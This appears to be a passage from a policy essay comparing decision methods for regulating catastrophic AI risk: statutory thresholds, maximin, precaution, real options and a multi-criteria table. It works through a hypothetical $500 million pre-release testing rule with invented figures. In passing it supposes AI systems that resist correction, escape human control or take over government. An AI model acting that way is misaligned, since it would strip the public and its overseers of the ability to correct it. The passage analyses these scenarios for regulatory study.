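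That is tolerable, because a legislature can draw a somewhat arbitrary line and change it later. The larger problem is that the line specifies only how large the harm must be. An official still has to decide how probable a disaster must be before the risk is "material" or "imminent", and none of these definitions gives a number.

The state laws also count only single incidents. If AI systems defrauded 10,000 people of $200,000 each in separate crimes, the total would be $2 billion, but no incident would come near the threshold. Discrimination and loss of privacy don't count at any scale. Loss of control counts only if it could lead to enough deaths, injuries or property damage. AI systems that took over the government but kept everyone safe and prosperous might therefore not pose a catastrophic risk under these laws.

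### A table without a total

Officials can include such effects if they don't have to add them up. In multi-criteria analysis, they list the options, choose the criteria, and describe how each option performs on each criterion. Analysts often then score and weight the results and add them together, which puts everything back on one scale. They can instead stop before the total and have the deciding official write down the reasons for the choice.

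Gibson and Tang call for "more robust qualitative reasoning" about AI rules. A table is one way to provide it, though their summary doesn't include one. The table below compares the testing rule with doing nothing and with a ban on releasing powerful new models. The figures for the ban are invented and assume that it would halve the danger. The ranges for lives saved are based on yearly chances of disaster of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000.

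| | No rule | Testing rule | Ban on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average lives saved a year | 0 | 1 to 100 | 5 to 500 |
| Yearly cost to developers | 0 | $500 million | $50 billion |
| Deaths from delayed medical tools | 0 | Unknown, possibly hundreds a year | Unknown, possibly thousands a year |
| Public control over AI | Developers decide alone what is safe | Testers may find a model that resists correction before its release | No legal release, but developers may still use models internally |
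| Freedom to publish | Unchanged | Subject to a test | Lost for the banned models |
| New evidence about the danger | Whatever developers disclose | Results for every model tested | Little about how models behave in public use |
| Ease of reversal | Nobody can recall published weights | Repeal is possible, but companies don't recover their costs | Repeal is possible, but nobody recovers the lost years |

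The official first removes any option that is worse than another on at least one row of the table and better on none, which eliminates nothing here. The official then has to say which rows decided the matter, so that other people can check and dispute the reasons. An official who adopts the testing rule might write that the public should not have to rely on developers' own judgment about models that cannot be recalled once released, and that this is worth $500 million a year even if the tests save few lives. That official could promise to repeal the rule if testers miss most of the dangerous models that auditors plant among the safe ones, or if the tests routinely delay medical tools by more than a month. Another official could reject the rule from the same table because the deaths from delay might exceed the lives saved.

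The method's main failure is that it allows almost any conclusion. An official who has already decided can find a row that supports the decision. Whoever designs the table can also make one side look stronger by splitting a single concern into several rows, such as innovation, competitiveness and investment. An agency can limit this by publishing the rows before it fills them in, and by comparing its reasons with those it gave for earlier rules. If it spent $500 million for the sake of public control last year and refused to spend $50 million for the same purpose this year, it should explain the difference. These steps do not resolve Herlitz's objection that, without a common scale, several offices can each make a defensible choice and still waste money together.

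### The testing rule under all four

| Method | The judgment it needs | Answer on the $500 million rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict maximin | The worst credible outcome of each option | Reject it, because the disaster remains possible |
| Precaution with a range of probabilities | Whose estimates are credible | Adopt it if the highest credible estimate is above 1 in 2,600 |
| Real options | What people will learn, and which choices they can undo | Adopt it now if repeal is easy; otherwise compare a permanent rule with waiting and preparing |
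| Statutory threshold | How probable a risk must be to count | A million deaths is far above the line, but the line doesn't show whether the tests are worth their cost |
| Table with reasons | Which effects matter most | Either answer, with reasons |

Precaution has two rows in the table because its two versions disagree. None of the methods lets an official reject the rule merely because the probability is unknown. Strict maximin rejects it for a different reason, and that reason should make people doubt strict maximin more than the rule. An official could also easily use the table to defend a temporary rule, which weak precaution permits and which fits the real-options example. The agency would adopt the tests for two or three years, publish the results, and let the rule expire unless it can show that the tests found something. The expiry date makes the rule easier to undo, which addresses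 much of Rinehart's worry about locking in a mistake.

The methods would differ more clearly if everyone agreed that the yearly chance of the disaster was 1 in 1 million. The rule would then save an average of one life every ten years, a benefit worth $1.3 million a year. Maximin would give the same answer as before because it ignores probabilities. A million deaths would still exceed the statutory figure, though a judge would probably not call the risk imminent. An official using the table would have to justify spending $500 million a year for almost no reduction in deaths, and could cite only the rows on control and evidence.

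If AI instead caused 1,000 scattered deaths a year through bad medical advice, the statutory thresholds would not apply, because no single incident would kill more than 50 people. But cost-benefit analysis would work well, because researchers could count the deaths and see whether testing reduced them. If the tests prevented a tenth of the deaths, the rule would bring $1.3 billion in benefits and easily pass a cost-benefit test. A legislature that regulates AI only above a catastrophic threshold would leave this danger unregulated, even though cost-benefit analysis can handle it.

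Suppose, finally, that the danger is a permanent loss of control in which nobody dies. The state laws would not cover it unless it also threatened enough injuries or property damage. Maximin would count it only if the official ranked losing self-government among the worst outcomes. A real-options analysis would favour acting early because the loss is irreversible, but it could not show how much to spend. In the table, the official would enter the loss in the row on public control and would have to say in words how much it matters.
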